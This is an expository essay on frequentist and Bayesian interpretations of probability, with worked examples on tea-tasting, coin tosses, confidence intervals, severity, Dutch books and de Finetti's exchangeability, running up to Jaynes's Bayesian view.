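# Frequentist and Bayesian Interpretations of Probability in Scientific Inference, and Jaynes's Case for the Bayesian Side

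## What probability statements mean and how they enter scientific inference

Probability theory assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to events or statements and gives rules for combining those numbers. Scientists use it when their data fall short of proof, for instance when they ask whether a drug works or how heavy a particle is. Mathematicians largely agree on the rules, but people disagree about what the numbers mean, and this disagreement has produced two schools of statistics. Frequentists take a probability to be the long-run relative frequency of an outcome in repeated trials, and they judge a method of inference by how often it errs. Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, take a probability to be a degree of belief or plausibility given some information, and they revise it as data come in. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes (1922–1998), a leading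 advocate of the Bayesian view, held that probability theory is an extension of logic and that frequentist methods are either special cases of it or ad hoc.

### The rules and what they leave open

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard rules of probability in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out, each collection of possible outcomes gets a number, its probability. No probability may be negative, and the set of all possible outcomes has probability 1. If two collections have no outcome in common, the probability of the two together is the sum of their probabilities. So for a fair die the probability of an even throw is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. Given that the die shows an odd number,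 the probability that it shows a 1 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

These rules do not refer to belief or frequency. Lengths and masses also obey them when scaled so that the total is 1, though nobody thinks a length is a probability. The rules assign 0 to impossible events and 1 to certain ones, but otherwise they only derive new probabilities from given ones. Statisticians on both sides accept them, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an introduction to Bayesian statistics, attributes the whole difference between the schools to interpretation.

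Some probabilities look like facts about the physical world. A radium atom, for example, has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and a physicist can check this by counting decays in a large sample. Vervoort (2026) argues in *A unified interpretation of probability* that every experimental test of a probability in science comes down to measuring a relative frequency.

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace describes three urns, A, B and C, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), an English translation of a work from the 1810s. One urn holds only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows no more than this gives probability 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. If he learns that A holds white balls, his probability rises to 1/2, and if he then learns that B does too, it rises to 1. Only his information has changed,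 although his probability was about the balls in C. Laplace concluded that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

### Five cups of tea

A woman says she can tell by taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The English statistician Ronald Fisher made her claim the standard example of a statistical test. In the original version, reprinted from a 1935 book as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), she tastes eight cups, four of each kind, and picks out the four that got milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of choosing correctly. Fisher interpreted this probability as the frequency that the share of lucky successes would approach as the trials continued.

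The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) uses a smaller version, in which the experimenter tosses a fair coin for each of five cups to decide whether milk or tea goes in first. The cups will differ in thickness, strength and temperature, and the experimenter can't remove every such difference. But if the taster has no real ability, each answer has a probability of 1/2 of being correct whatever cue she uses, because a fair coin decided the order. The experimenter therefore needs no theory of how she guesses.

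This experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary of statistics. The *sample space* is the set of all possible data sets, here the 2⁵ = 32 strings of five right or wrong answers. A *parameter* is an unknown number that fixes the probabilities of the data. Here it is θ, her probability of naming any one cup correctly, and the hypothesis that she is guessing is θ = 1/2. A *statistic* is any quantity calculated from the data alone, such as the number of cups she gets right. The *sampling distribution* is the set of probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the possible data sets. This table shows it for the number of correct cups, first if she is guessing and then if she has a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup.

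| Cups right | Guessing (θ = 1/2) | Some ability (θ = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.237 |

Each column is a sampling distribution and adds up to 1, apart from rounding. Once she has named all five cups correctly, the bottom row gives the probability of that result under each hypothesis. Statisticians call this probability, taken as a function of the hypothesis, the *likelihood*. Likelihoods need not add up to 1. If θ can take any value from 0 to 1, the likelihood of five right answers is θ⁵, which is largest at θ = 1. So the data are most probable under the hypothesis that she never errs, but this does not make that hypothesis the most probable one, and few people would believe it after five cups.

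Fisher's kind of test uses the probabilities in the first column. If she is guessing, the probability of five right answers out of five is 1/32, about 3 per cent. By convention, an experimenter rejects a hypothesis when the result falls in a region of the sample space, usually the extreme end, that has a probability of at most 5 per cent under that hypothesis. With five cups, only a perfect score meets this threshold, because the probability of getting four or more right by guessing is 6/32, about 19 per cent. She got all five right, so the experimenter rejects the hypothesis that she is guessing.

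The 0.03 is a long-run frequency. If many people who were only guessing took the test, about three in a hundred would pass and be wrongly credited with the ability. The experimenter probably wants to know whether *this* woman has the ability, and the 0.03 is not an answer to that question.

### Bayes' theorem and the second answer

To get from the data back to the hypothesis takes one piece of algebra. Multiply out the definition of conditional probability and the result is the *product rule*: the probability that two things both hold is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. It is the third proposition in Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), and the fourth of Laplace's general principles. Write H for a hypothesis and D for the data. "H and D" is the same statement as "D and H", so the rule gives its probability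 in two ways:

P(H) × P(D | H) = P(D) × P(H | D)

Divide both sides by P(D), which must not be zero, and the result is *Bayes' theorem*:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the data into account. P(H | D) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses under consideration, so it doesn't have to be guessed separately.

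For the tea-taster, suppose that only the two hypotheses in the table are in play, and that the experimenter, being sceptical, thinks guessing twice as probable as ability. The priors are then 2/3 for guessing and 1/3 for ability. The likelihoods for five right answers are (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 and (3/4)⁵ = 243/1024. So

P(ability | five right) = (1/3 × 243/1024) / (1/3 × 243/1024 + 2/3 × 1/32) = 243/307

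or about 0.79. That leaves about 0.21 for guessing. The probability that she would score five if she were guessing is 0.03, and the probability that she is guessing, given that she scored five, is 0.21, nearly seven times as large. People confuse the two constantly, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to count heads. Imagine 3,072 women of whom one third, 1,024, have the ability. On average 243 of these get all five cups right. Of the other 2,048, who guess, 64 do. The frequentist's 1/32 is 64 out of the 2,048 guessers. The Bayesian's 243/307 is the share of able women among the 307 who pass.

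The second count depends on how many able women there were to begin with. With a prior of 1/2, the posterior is 0.88. With a prior of 1/100, on the grounds that such palates are rare, it is only 0.07, so luck is still the more likely explanation after a perfect score. In both cases the data multiply the odds on ability by 243/32, about 7.6, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods, known as the *Bayes factor*. The test that gave 1/32 used no prior and did not need a definite alternative to guessing, but it still took judgement to choose five cups and a limit of 5 per cent. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, warns on similar grounds against calling frequentist practice free of prior information, since such information routinely enters through the assumptions behind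 a trial's design.

### Where the schools part

*Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a work on particle physics, counts Bayes' theorem as valid under either interpretation. A frequentist can apply it to the 3,072 women because the prior of 1/3 is a real proportion in a real population. The two sides disagree about whether a probability can be given to a hypothesis that is simply true or false, or to a constant that has one fixed but unknown value. Frequentists say it cannot. A hypothesis does not come out true in some share of trials, and *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives the usual reason for excluding parameters, which is that they are not random events that anyone could observe. Bayesians say it can, because they use probability to describe what someone knows about the constant, and that knowledge can be partial even though the constant is not random. *VERaiPHY* (2026),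 a guide to statistics for physicists, uses the example of the mass of the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. A Bayesian can say that this mass has probability 0.9 of lying in a certain range, but a frequentist considers that statement meaningless because the mass has only one value.

### How the two schools arose

Richard Price sent his late friend Bayes's essay to the Royal Society in 1763. Bayes wanted to use the number of times an event has happened and failed to find the chance that its probability lies between two given values. He modelled the problem with a ball thrown onto a level table, equally likely to stop anywhere, which amounts to a uniform prior. He defined probability by how much a prospect of gain is worth, and Price explained that this was to avoid quarrels over the word. Laplace independently reached a more general form of the method in 1774.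 He applied it to years of barometer readings in Paris and found odds of more than 300,000 to 1 that the small daily rise and fall of the pressure had a regular cause.

*When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006) traces the later history of the method, which became known as "inverse probability" and dominated statistical practice into the twentieth century. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn and others argued that it did not fit with objective probabilities and that its uniform priors were unjustified. They had no systematic alternative, so working statisticians kept using it.

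Fisher learned inverse probability as a student at Cambridge but moved away from it between 1912 and 1922. His 1922 paper introduced likelihood as the basis of estimation, and his *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) gave scientists their tests of significance. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two younger statisticians in London, thought those tests lacked mathematical detail. Starting in 1928, they built a theory of testing based on error rates, and Neyman added confidence intervals. Fisher fought them bitterly, but a mixture of his methods and theirs soon displaced inverse probability.

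The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys defended probability as reasonable degree of belief from 1919 onward, at first with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. He and Fisher debated the question in print in the early 1930s without resolving it, and he published his own system in *Theory of Probability* in 1939. In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox argued that any consistent numerical scale of belief has to follow the ordinary rules of probability. The dispute is older than the names for its two sides. "Frequentist" first appeared in the main English-language statistics journals in 1936, and the earliest known use of "Bayesian" in print is in a 1950 volume of Fisher's.

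In 1957 Jaynes used Cox's argument and Jeffreys's programme to recast statistical mechanics, the physics of heat in terms of molecules, as a problem of reasoning from incomplete information. His book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, dedicated to Jeffreys, came out in 2003, five years after Jaynes died. The frequency view still has defenders. Vervoort holds that a probability has a definite value only for events that can recur under similar conditions and whose frequencies stabilize. He argues that Jaynes's Bayesianism can be brought under this definition, while Jaynes claimed nearly the reverse about the frequentists.

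## The frequentist position: probability as long-run frequency

A casino can predict its yearly takings from roulette even though it can't predict any single spin. Frequentists take probability theory to be the study of such regularities, in which single results vary but their proportions in a long series hold steady. On this view, people can measure a probability by counting, and two scientists who disagree about one can collect more data. The philosopher Titelbaum (2024) thinks this promise partly explains the hold that frequentist methods have on textbooks and journals. For a long time, people thought only frequentist methods could put statistics on "a firm, objective footing", because Bayesian methods seemed to depend on each person's prior commitments.

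Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, joked that the credit for discovering stable long-run frequencies belongs to the first crook who loaded his dice. The crook must have noticed that how often a die falls on each face is a lasting property of the die, as measurable as its size and weight. He must also have tossed the loaded die many times to learn its new frequencies, which he needed to make money. Neyman thought much of science follows the same steps. Researchers find frequencies that look stable, guess a chance mechanism that would produce them, and then work out rules for acting on observations so as to succeed as often as possible.

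### Collectives and the gambler who can't win

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises (1883–1953) gave the frequency view an exact form in 1919. *Roots of Randomness*, a thesis chapter on his work, describes this as the first axiomatisation of probability. His *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941) starts from what he called a *collective*, an endless sequence of results from one kind of observation. A life insurer's collective might have a 1 for each healthy man of 40 who reaches 41 and a 0 for each who dies first. If n_A of the first n results are of kind A, the ratio n_A/n must approach a fixed limit as n grows, and that limit is the probability of A in the collective.

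The sequence must also be random. In the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the frequency of ones tends to 1/2, but a gambler who bet on 1 after every 0 would never lose. Von Mises ruled out such sequences with the idea of a *place selection*, a rule that picks results out of the sequence using only each result's position and the results before it. "Bet only after three ones in a row" and "bet only on prime-numbered throws" are both place selections. In a collective, every such rule leaves the limiting frequencies unchanged. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, describes this condition as the mathematical equivalent of the impossibility of a gambling system.

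A puzzle from the lecture shows why the theory needs this condition. Two players play sets of three games, and whoever wins two games takes the set. In real play they skip the third game once someone has won the first two, so the next set starts sooner. The puzzle is whether skipping changes the share of sets each player wins. If a player wins single games with probability p and loses them with probability q = 1 − p, his share is p³ + 3p²q with full sets and p² + 2p²q with shortened ones, and these are equal because p + q = 1. But both formulas assume that two wins in a row have probability p², which is true only if the sequence is random. If his results instead repeat the pattern win, win, loss, loss, loss, he takes 2/5 of the full sets and 1/2 of the shortened ones.

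Early critics doubted that collectives could exist. If every conceivable rule counts as a place selection, then for any sequence some rule picks out exactly the 1s, and no sequence qualifies as a collective. In 1938 the mathematician Abraham Wald answered this objection by showing that for any list of rules that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, infinitely many sequences satisfy von Mises's conditions. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed a natural list, namely the rules that a mechanical computation could carry out. The definition is therefore consistent, provided that it specifies in advance which place selections are allowed.

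The definition also restricts the word "probability", which, as the English philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in his review of von Mises's book (Broad (1937)), then has a meaning only in reference to a collective. Von Mises fully accepted this. "In no case is a probability value attached to a single event by itself," he told the statisticians, and he refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. He saw no loss in this, since physicists also give "energy" a precise sense that leaves out much of its everyday use, and nobody faults physics for it.

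### Why a hypothesis gets no probability

Neyman preferred Kolmogorov's axioms to collectives as mathematics, but he shared von Mises's aims. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), he explains why, on this view, unknown constants have no probabilities other than 0 or 1. The thousandth decimal of π was unknown to him, yet no experiment could make it come out differently. The same goes for the average income of people living in London in 1935. The probability that this average lay between £100 and £300 is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and one has to find the average to know which. But the probability that a randomly drawn digit of π is a 7 makes sense, because repeated draws would give different digits.

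Neyman had no objection to Bayes' theorem. He called it a theoretically perfect solution to the problem of estimating a parameter, provided that the parameter varies from case to case and its distribution is known. He thought scientists could rarely meet these conditions. In his 1977 article he describes a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. Each patient's true level is one draw from a population, so the prior is the frequency distribution of true levels in that population. The clinic doesn't know this distribution because it has only imperfect measurements, but the statistician Herbert Robbins had found ways to estimate it from the measurements themselves, an approach called *empirical Bayes*.

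In 1937 Neyman also conceded that several theories of probability could be legitimate, as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry both are. Later participants in the debate often forgot this. He granted that Jeffreys's theory, unlike his own, could give a probability to the London income, and he thought the choice between theories was a matter of personal taste, influenced by convenience and the empirical facts. So the claim that a hypothesis has no probability follows from his definition of probability. A Bayesian who uses another definition doesn't contradict it, and the two sides have to argue about which definition serves science better.

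Neyman argued that scientists have to act on hypotheses and can control how often their actions go wrong. He called this *inductive behaviour*, in contrast to the "inductive reasoning" that Fisher wanted from statistics. For example, a geneticist has to decide whether to keep working as if Mendel's laws hold. Neyman offered her a rule for deciding and a statement of how often such rules fail.

### One hundred tosses of a coin

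Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out whether it favours heads, and 59 tosses come up heads. Let p be the coin's probability of heads, so that the hypothesis of fairness is p = 1/2.

Fisher would calculate the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as this one if the coin is fair. The probability of 59 or more heads is about 0.044, so either the coin isn't fair or something fairly rare has happened. The smaller the p-value, the stronger the reason to doubt that the coin is fair. With 70 heads, the p-value would be about 0.00004. As with the tea-taster, Fisher doesn't need a rival hypothesis for this test. A large p-value doesn't prove that the coin is fair.

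Neyman and Pearson asked why a test should reject fairness for high numbers of heads rather than for some other set of results. They drew on the French mathematician Émile Borel, who had insisted that researchers choose the criterion for a test before they look at the data. Consider the rule "reject fairness if exactly 56 heads come up". A fair coin gives exactly 56 heads with probability 0.039, so this rule wrongly rejects a fair coin less often than the rule "reject at 59 or more". Its fault shows only when the coin is biased. A coin with p = 0.6 gives exactly 56 heads less than 6 per cent of the time, so the rule rarely detects the bias.

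A test can therefore go wrong in two ways. A *type I error* is rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true, and a *type II error* is failing to reject it when it is false. The *power* of a test against a particular alternative is the probability that it rejects the tested hypothesis when that alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson proposed fixing an acceptable type I error rate and then choosing the most powerful test that meets it. For alternatives in which the coin favours heads, the resulting rule is to reject fairness when the number of heads is high. The table shows three such rules for 100 tosses.

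| Reject fairness at | Type I error rate | Power if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 heads or more | 0.184 | 0.87 |
| 59 heads or more | 0.044 | 0.62 |
| 63 heads or more | 0.006 | 0.31 |

Rejecting at 59 heads or more misses a coin with p = 0.6 about 38 times in 100. A stricter threshold rejects fewer fair coins but misses more biased ones, and only more data can reduce both errors. With 220 tosses and rejection at 123 heads or more, the type I error rate is about 0.046 and the power about 0.90. Neyman complained that most textbook writers had neglected power. He described an experiment with a type I error rate of 0.01 and a power of only 0.02 against an error large enough to matter, and said it was not worth performing.

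Neyman acknowledged that choosing which hypothesis to test involves judgement. He called the more important error the type I error. When a regulator tests whether a food additive causes cancer, the manufacturer most wants to avoid a false alarm, while consumers most want to avoid false reassurance, so the two would test opposite hypotheses. Frequentists claim objectivity for the error rates that follow from this choice, but the choice itself is personal.

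Fisher never accepted Neyman and Pearson's test. Under it, 59 heads and 70 heads lead to the same decision with the same error rate of 0.044, although 70 heads is stronger evidence. Fisher thought such rules suited a factory that accepts or rejects batches of goods, but that a scientist wants to learn from the particular result. Most textbooks now combine the two approaches, reporting a p-value as Fisher did and using a fixed threshold as Neyman and Pearson did, often without saying that they come from rival theories.

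### What the long run consists of

Neyman's long run is all the tests that scientists carry out, on galaxies, road traffic, radiation and the weather. He therefore considered it a misunderstanding to object, as people often do, that nobody repeats the same experiment forever. If a thousand researchers each test a different true hypothesis, half with a type I error rate of 0.05 and half with 0.01, they will wrongly reject about 30. The experiments needn't resemble one another, as long as they are roughly independent and have the error rates the researchers think they have.

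That last condition can fail in the field. Neyman described Whitetop, a five-year American trial in which aircraft seeded clouds to make rain on randomly chosen days. Rainfall was about 20 per cent lower on seeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. Neyman and his colleagues then found that seeded days had also been drier in the hours before seeding began and at places 90 to 180 miles away, partly upwind, which seeding could not have caused. Neyman suspected that the crews had stayed on the ground when storms threatened, even on days picked for seeding. If so, the calculated error rates assumed a random choice of days that nobody had made. He concluded that funders should audit an experiment's randomisation as well as its accounts.

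### Confidence intervals and coverage

Scientists usually want an estimate with a margin of error as well as a verdict. Neyman's 1937 paper gave them one that needs no prior. Let E stand for the data and θ for the unknown constant. Neyman looked for two functions of the data, a lower limit L(E) and an upper limit U(E), such that

P( L(E) ≤ θ ≤ U(E) | θ ) = α

for every possible value of θ, and whatever the values of any other unknown parameters. He called the interval from L(E) to U(E) a *confidence interval* and α its confidence coefficient. The probability on the left is the interval's *coverage*, the share of repetitions in which the procedure catches the true value. In this formula θ stands still and the limits move, because they depend on data that vary from one repetition to the next.

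To build such an interval, a statistician chooses, for each possible value of θ, a set of results that has probability α if that value is true. The interval contains every value of θ whose set includes the observed data. For the coin with 59 heads and α = 0.95, the interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.69. Coverage for a coin can't be exactly 0.95 at every p because the number of heads must be a whole number, so statisticians usually accept coverage of at least 0.95 or approximately 0.95.

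Many procedures can have the same coverage but give intervals of different lengths. Neyman's example uses ten measurements drawn uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown θ. One 90 per cent interval for θ runs from about 1.54 to 2.86 times their average. Another runs from the largest measurement to about 1.26 times that measurement. Neyman simulated 100 experiments by computer, and both kinds of interval contained θ about 90 times. But the interval based on the largest measurement is on average little more than a third as long, so it is clearly better.

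Neyman warned his readers not to put the numbers from a finished experiment into the formula. Suppose the limits are 1 and 3. The probability that θ lies between them is 1 if θ is 2, and 0 if θ is 5. The 0.95 is the probability that the procedure will produce limits that contain θ. He compared the statistician to the owner of a gambling bank, who wins with a fixed probability however the gamblers choose to bet. Learning that the ball has stopped at number 1 doesn't help the owner guess where they put their money.

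An interval can therefore have exactly its stated coverage and still be a poor guide to a particular case. Von Mises, who admired Neyman's method, gave an example in his lecture. Someone knows that θ lies between 0 and 1 and makes one measurement x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. The statement "θ lies between x and 10x" is right 90 per cent of the time. But if x is 0.3, it places θ between 0.3 and 3, when the person already knows that θ is between 0.3 and 1. Much of Jaynes's attack on confidence intervals relies on cases in which the data are more informative than the coverage.

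### Severity: error rates as evidence

Neyman's theory seems to give the scientist no answer about this particular coin or tea-taster. Since the 1990s, the American philosopher Deborah Mayo has worked on a reply that keeps the error rates and reads them as evidence. On her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test with them, meaning that the data fit the claim and that the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Passing a test that a false claim would also probably pass is weak evidence, just as passing an exam that nearly everyone passes shows little about a student.

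After 59 heads, the severity of the claim that the coin's p exceeds 0.55 is the probability that a coin with p = 0.55 would give 59 heads or fewer, which is about 0.82. The calculation uses 0.55 because, of all the values that would make the claim false, it is the hardest to rule out. Counting only results with fewer than 59 heads lowers the severity to 0.76, though the two calculations agree when the data are continuous. The same data support "p exceeds 0.5" with severity 0.97 and "p exceeds 0.6" with severity only 0.46. They are therefore good evidence of some bias but poor evidence of a large one, a distinction that the verdict "reject" leaves out.

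Severity guards against the common mistake of treating a statistically significant result as evidence of a large effect. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 5,100 heads. A fair coin gives at least that many heads only about 2 per cent of the time, so the usual test rejects fairness. But the claim that p exceeds 0.52 has a severity of only about 0.02. The experimenter has good evidence of a bias, but also good evidence that it is tiny. Severity also helps when a test fails to reject fairness. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the claim that p is at most 0.6 has severity 0.94, but the claim that p is at most 0.55 has only 0.69, so the result is not good evidence that the coin is fair.

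Severity resembles the probability that a claim is true, and in simple problems the two values are close. A Bayesian who starts with all values of p equally probable gives "p exceeds 0.55" a posterior probability of about 0.79 after 59 heads. Mayo insists that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. It ignores how plausible the claim was beforehand, so it stays the same whether biased coins are common or very rare. Her supporters consider this a virtue because nobody can raise a claim's severity by believing in it. Bayesians object that this discards information any sensible person would use. They also object that severity depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, which conflicts with the likelihood principle.

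### Objections to the definition

The simplest frequency theory identifies a probability with an actual proportion in a finite set of cases. John Venn held this view when discussing the proportion of boys among births. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with it. A coin tossed once and then destroyed would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. Every coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased by definition. A coin that landed heads in 9 of its 10 tosses could not be fair, though a good theory of chance should allow a fair coin to give that result by luck.

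Von Mises avoided this by using infinite sequences, but nobody will ever toss a coin infinitely often. He replied that geometry uses infinite straight lines even though every line people meet is finite. In papers from 1997 and 2009, the Australian philosopher Alan Hájek gives fifteen arguments against identifying probabilities with finite frequencies and fifteen against identifying them with the limits of imagined infinite sequences. One is that a limiting frequency depends on the order of the sequence. The limiting frequency of even numbers is a half if the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but a quarter if they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place. Time seems to give coin tosses a natural order, but tosses on a train that moves back and forth have a different order in space. Another problem is that any finite run of results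 is compatible with any limit, so strictly speaking the data never determine a limiting frequency.

It also seems possible for a fair coin to land heads forever. The usual answer is that this has probability zero. Von Mises replied that "probability zero" means nothing until someone has chosen a way of measuring sets of sequences, and that different choices make different limiting frequencies certain. Calling the exceptions negligible therefore assumes the probabilities in advance. This is a good objection to deriving the frequency view from pure mathematics, but it doesn't remove the intuition that a fair coin could land heads forever. In von Mises's theory, a coin that did so would have probability 1 of heads.

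Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations*, defends hypothetical frequencies by noting that physicists often use limits without believing in any infinite object. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which tends to 0 as the radius r grows. Zero is a good approximation for very large spheres, though no infinite sphere exists. Steeger likewise treats a probability as a limiting value that approximates a roughly stable frequency in a finite series of trials, and most of Hájek's arguments become warnings against taking the infinite series literally. This seems to answer the objection about infinity. It helps less with a coin tossed only once, which has no stable frequency to approximate, and Steeger claims to cover only the objective probabilities that appear in science.

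Single events raise the *reference class problem*. What is the probability that a certain Mr X will die this year? The answer differs for men, for men over 40 and for male smokers over 40, and Mr X belongs to all these groups. Von Mises saw that narrowing the group until it fits him exactly leaves only Mr X, and no frequency at all. He concluded that "the probability of death" has no meaning for an individual. This is no obstacle for insurers, who deal in groups, but Mr X and his doctor have to make a decision about one man, and they need some way of moving from the groups to him. The Encyclopedia adds that von Mises's rule would also rule out a probability for a group of a million men, which is no more an infinite sequence than one man is. It also allows that other interpretations may have a similar problem. A Bayesian can give Mr X a probability, but has to judge what his age and smoking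 imply for him, usually from the same group frequencies.

These objections concern what "probability" means and don't affect the arithmetic of the coin test or the coverage formula. A person can use frequentist methods while thinking of chance as a physical tendency of the coin, or as whatever obeys Kolmogorov's axioms. Neyman said in 1937 that his theory was "entirely independent" of whether observed frequencies settle down, though its applications depended on it. Hájek similarly calls finite frequentism good methodology but bad analysis. Conversely, von Mises, the strictest frequentist about meaning, used Bayes' theorem wherever he had a prior frequency to put into it. He saw no contradiction between the theorem and confidence intervals, and called many statisticians' hostility towards it completely unfounded.

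## The Bayesian position and Jaynes's version of it

Bayesians let a doctor who must decide how to treat Mr X assign a probability to his dying this year, but they disagree about what that number measures. Personal Bayesians, such as the English philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) and the American statistician Leonard Savage (1917–1971), say it measures how strongly one person believes something. On their view, a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another but are otherwise up to that person. Objective Bayesians, such as the English economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946), Jeffreys and Jaynes, say it measures how far a body of information supports a statement, so two people with the same information should assign the same probability.

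### Betting prices

Both kinds of Bayesian have to explain why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and de Finetti, in papers from 1930 onward, independently found the same explanation. They measured belief by betting. For a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, a person's probability for rain is the price, in pounds, at which he would as readily buy the ticket as sell it.

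Suppose someone pays £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he is certain to lose £0.20. If he values each ticket at only £0.30, a bookmaker can buy both from him for £0.60 and collect £1, and he loses £0.40. He avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1. De Finetti called prices *coherent* if no combination of bets at those prices loses money for certain. Gamblers and philosophers call a combination that is certain to lose a Dutch book.

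A similar trick works against a bettor who breaks the rule for conditional probability. Suppose he prices a £1 ticket at £0.50 for rain, £0.50 for no rain, and £0.20 for "it rains and the match is cancelled". He also offers £0.60 for a conditional ticket, which pays £1 if it rains and the match is cancelled, pays nothing if it rains and the match is played, and refunds his £0.60 if it stays dry. The bookmaker sells him that ticket. She then buys from him, at his prices, a £1 ticket on rain and cancellation for £0.20 and a £0.60 ticket on dry weather for £0.30. Her two tickets pay exactly what his conditional ticket pays in every case, so he loses £0.10 whatever happens. Given his other prices, the only safe price for the conditional ticket is £0.40, which is 0.20 divided by 0.50, as the definition of conditional probability requires. Bayes' theorem follows from that definition.

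Prices that obey the rules of probability never allow a Dutch book. At such prices, the average net gain from any combination of tickets, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is zero, so the combination can't lose in every outcome. But the argument covers only bets made at one time. It establishes what the bettor should pay today for the conditional ticket, not what he should believe tomorrow once it has rained. Bayesians add the rule that his new probability should equal his old conditional one, which needs a further argument about bets placed on different days.

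A ticket price is also an imperfect measure of belief. Cautious people offer less than they think a ticket is worth. Many people would buy a ticket at £0.50 but sell it only at £0.70, so their prices give a range, not a single number. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of degrees of belief. He made them part of a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

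Savage developed this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which starts from choices of every kind. One of his conditions for consistent choice is that a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone who meets a short list of such conditions chooses as if he had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome. The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people break these conditions. Savage broke them himself and on reflection decided that he had made a mistake, so his conditions describe how people should choose rather than how they do.

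Coherence restricts only how a person's beliefs relate to one another. One forecaster may give rain a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both are coherent if they give dry weather 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. De Finetti welcomed this freedom. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* takes its title from his best-known slogan, which means that probabilities exist only in people's minds. In his essay *Probabilism*, he compared his view to that of the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, who wanted science to stick to observations. De Finetti thought natural laws would lose no practical value if people regarded them as laws of thought for making forecasts.

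### How belief connects with frequency

If probability is only opinion, it is hard to explain why anyone should count coin tosses. Frequentists describe 100 tosses as independent trials with an unknown probability p of heads, but de Finetti thought nothing in the world corresponds to p. He also can't simply call the tosses independent, because someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, independently of the others, will still give it 1/2 after 100 heads in a row.

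De Finetti's solution was a weaker judgement called *exchangeability*. A person regards tosses as exchangeable if his probability for a series of results depends only on how many heads it contains. For example, he might give two heads a probability of 1/3, two tails 1/3, and the two mixed orders 1/6 each. His probability for heads on the first toss is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Once he has seen a head, his probability for a second one is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, so he learns from the first toss without assuming an unknown p.

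De Finetti then proved his representation theorem. If someone regards a series of coin tosses as exchangeable however long it gets, his probabilities are exactly those of a person who believes that the coin has some fixed chance of heads, puts a prior distribution on that chance, and treats the tosses as independent given its value. Exchangeability also makes him sure that the frequency of heads will settle down in the long run, and the prior is his opinion about where it will settle. So he can use the frequentist's model of the coin without believing in objective chances.

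The theorem also explains why people with different opinions come to agree. Suppose one person starts with all values of p equally probable. Another trusts the coin as much as if he had already seen twenty tosses split evenly. After 59 heads in 100 tosses, they give the next head probabilities of 0.588 and 0.575. After 5,900 heads in 10,000, both give 0.59 to two decimals. Only someone who had ruled out values near 0.59 from the start would still disagree with them.

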